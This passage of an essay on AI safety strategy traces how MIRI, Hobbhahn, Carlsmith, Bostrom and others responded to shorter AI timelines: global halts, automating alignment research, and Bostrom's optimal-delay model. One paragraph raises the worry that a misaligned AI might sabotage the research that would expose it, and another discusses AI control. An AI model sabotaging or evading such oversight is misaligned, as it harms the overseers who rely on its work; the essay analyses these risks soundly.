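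Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better AI algorithms, because they regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom. The treaty they propose has no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, with help from people genetically engineered to be far more intelligent.

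That delay would probably have to last decades. In 2013, Carl Shulman estimated that genetic engineering would take forty to fifty years to produce better AI researchers, even on a fast path. According to Bourgon's post, Yudkowsky and Soares believed by 2024 that people should not attempt technical alignment with their current level of ability.

Someone who believes this thinks a long wait is necessary whatever the forecasts, but the forecasts affect whether it takes a treaty to delay AI that long. If AI were a century away, people could become smarter before it arrived without a treaty. Assuming AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, a median arrival time nine years away gives about a 2% chance of fifty years without it. Yudkowsky's 2013 median of 22 years would have given about 21%.

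### Having AI do the safety research

Other researchers accepted equally short timelines and still put research first. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote in *What's the short timeline plan?* that by 2027 AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading laboratory with no loss of ability. He worried that so few detailed public plans existed for this.

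A comment on Hobbhahn's post points out that he assumed governments would not react in time. That left only the companies and the people who could influence them to act, so the main tools were automated research and "control", meaning stopping an AI from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals. The early writers had also planned around research because they thought delaying AI was infeasible. Hobbhahn still assumed this on a much shorter timeline, while MIRI had begun to doubt it.

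According to *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, the stated strategy of most frontier AI companies is to automate some safety work. The post argues that this automation is unavoidable because safety already gets less work than capabilities, capabilities research will be automated anyway, and people will struggle to make superhuman AI safe without AI's help. But it says that simply building AGI and asking it to "do alignment research" is a bad plan.

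In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument more fully in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of difficult work, and if timelines are short, people may not be able to do it fast enough. Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI could do much of this research first, and the results could help people safely automate the harder conceptual research. He thinks there is "a real shot" at this, but also many ways to fail.

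This plan changes how much research can be done in a year. In the earlier worked example, safety research needed 3,000 researcher-years, and a field that began with 10 people in 2012 finished in 2037. By 2026 that field would have 82 people and have done about 480 researcher-years of work. If AI then supplied the equivalent of 5,000 more researchers, the remaining work would take about six months. Even work that has to be done in sequence would speed up if the AI thought much faster than people, as a MIRI research fellow had suggested in 2013.

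Capabilities research speeds up as well, however. As in the first section, let $W_s$ and $W_c$ be the work left in safety and capabilities, and $r_s$ and $r_c$ the amounts that people complete each year. If AI multiplies these rates by $k_s$ and $k_c$, safety research finishes first when

$$\frac{W_s}{k_s r_s}<\frac{W_c}{k_c r_c}.$$

If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, $k_s$ and $k_c$ cancel, and the race ends sooner with the same winner. Automation helps safety only if it speeds up safety research more, or if companies give safety a larger share of the AI labour. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* describes this as a question of differential technological development, the idea behind the 2012 strategy.

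However, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do, partly because capabilities get more funding. A reader of Carlsmith's essay thought capabilities research might be easier to automate because developers can judge it by objective measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure. People have to rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment, and they may not survive a serious mistake.

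Automation also makes unfinished human research more valuable. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that a thirty-year research program can be worth pursuing even if AI is five years away, because researchers could hand even a very incomplete program to AI systems to continue. Without this starting point, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. MIRI's old theoretical work could still be useful in this way, even though MIRI no longer expects people to finish it in time.

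The main objection is that people would have to trust these systems before solving the problem of making AI trustworthy. An AI with the wrong goals might sabotage the research that would expose it. The plan's supporters can reply that the first AI systems that do this research need not be superintelligent and that people could still check much of their work, but this answers the objection only for work that people know how to check.

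*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Someone eventually has to judge whether a new system is safe enough to use. Researchers can't test this by giving a very advanced AI the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to measure substitutes such as honesty. There are no clear criteria for deciding whether a substitute measures the right thing, and people's judgement about it is systematically flawed. The direction of a large body of research is hard to supervise for similar reasons.

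Bowkis and colleagues fear that the result could be "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments", which would lead people to deploy a dangerous system by mistake. This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's plan, because the final judgement depends on the conceptual work he considers hardest to automate. Wei Dai raised much the same worry about philosophical work in 2013.

### Bostrom's short wait at the end

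Bostrom had helped make extinction from AI a serious subject, but in 2026 he argued against delaying superintelligence for long to make it safer. In his paper, he considers when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. He points out that these people are already in danger, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

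Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that if superintelligence went well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of about 40 years, so launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

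His next model allows a delay, during which safety research reduces the risk. Let $p_0$ be the risk if launch happens now and $r$ the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is $m_0=1/40$ before launch and $m_1=1/1400$ after a successful one. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. A starting risk of 50% leads to these delays:

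| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In this model, the best delay is longest when research makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, people die while waiting and gain little safety, and if it is very fast, they soon have most of the safety they could get. The best delay can still be long for someone who has lost hope in alignment research, as MIRI had. It is about 35 years if the starting risk is 99% and research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year. Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore partly about how likely disaster is and partly about values, because launching after those 35 years would still carry a 69% risk of killing everyone.

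In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time before developers have a working, deployable AGI from the time after. He expects safety research to progress moderately in the first phase, when nobody can study the real system. Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly and use its abilities, so progress may be very rapid for weeks or months and then fast for about a year. After that, the easier problems run out. In this model, the best pause usually starts right after AGI becomes possible and lasts from a few months to a few years. In many scenarios, even reaching AGI sooner is worthwhile.

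Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The 2012 strategy required researchers to finish before anyone built dangerous AI, whereas Bostrom would leave much of the work until developers have the AI but have not yet released it widely. His model, in which the catastrophe can happen only at launch, assumes that people can contain such a system while they study it. The early writers would have questioned that assumption.

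He also lists ways in which trying to pause AI could backfire:

- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, so people become less willing to pause later.
- Development may move to military projects or less careful countries.
- Hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends.
- A temporary pause may become permanent, or require a dangerous amount of government control.

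He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that whoever leads now is only a few months ahead. An international ban of the kind MIRI wants could avoid some problems of national bans, such as exceptions for the military, but he thinks it has the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

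In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's analysis. He objected that it left out future generations, who had been central to Bostrom's earlier work, and ignored the question of consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He was also disturbed that the analysis sometimes favours launching immediately at a 95% risk of disaster. In the simplest timing model, this happens only if safety research removes less than about 0.06% of the remaining risk a year, which makes waiting almost useless.

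Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers" and says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk. Such an analysis would probably favour longer delays. In a 2003 paper, he had shown that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. We can learn little from his new conclusion about how shorter timelines changed his mind, because he was answering a different question.

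### What else changed

MIRI's record is the best available test of how the strategy held up as dates came closer, but other things changed at the same time:

| Year | Expected date of AGI | State of MIRI's research | MIRI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Moderately more likely before 2035 | Good progress on logic, little on goals | Research, with closer ties to AI companies |
| 2018 | Uncertain, but many staff alarmed | New directions looked promising | Faster and mostly private research |
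| 2020 | Too close for the current pace | Main program had largely failed | Search for better research |
| 2023–24 | Median nine years away | Little hope of success in time | Campaign for an international halt |

The first two rows come closest to showing the effect of shorter timelines alone. When MIRI expected AGI somewhat sooner but was still hopeful about its research, it did more research. By 2020 it had lost much of that hope but still did not propose a halt. It began to seek one only in 2023, when politics had also changed.

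Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. MIRI had not expected this much interest. It still considered its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

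ChatGPT helped both to shorten timelines and to create the new openness to a slowdown, so it is hard to say what MIRI would have done if AI had come closer without the public noticing. Its behaviour in 2020 suggests that it would have kept looking for research ideas, at least for a while.

Language models also let safety researchers in 2023 run experiments on AI that held conversations and wrote code, whereas in 2013 they had to reason about systems that did not exist. This helped researchers who worked on current systems much more than it helped MIRI, which had mainly worked on an alternative to the way developers train those systems. MIRI had argued in 2018 that even major progress in making such systems more robust would leave AGI "too opaque to align in practice". The same advance could therefore make MIRI less hopeful about research and other researchers more hopeful.

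The AI companies' choice is weaker evidence about timelines. They want to build more capable AI, and a plan that uses it for safety research lets them continue, so they might have preferred this plan even if they had expected AI in fifty years. Hobbhahn's support for research is more informative because he worked outside those companies, though he also assumed governments would not act in time.

Knowing what someone did after losing faith in the research, while still expecting AI to be far away, would help separate the effect of shorter timelines from the effect of the difficulty of the research. When MIRI polled its staff in 2023, one researcher expected AGI to take 52 years. Bourgon's post includes that answer, but not what the researcher thought of campaigning for a halt.
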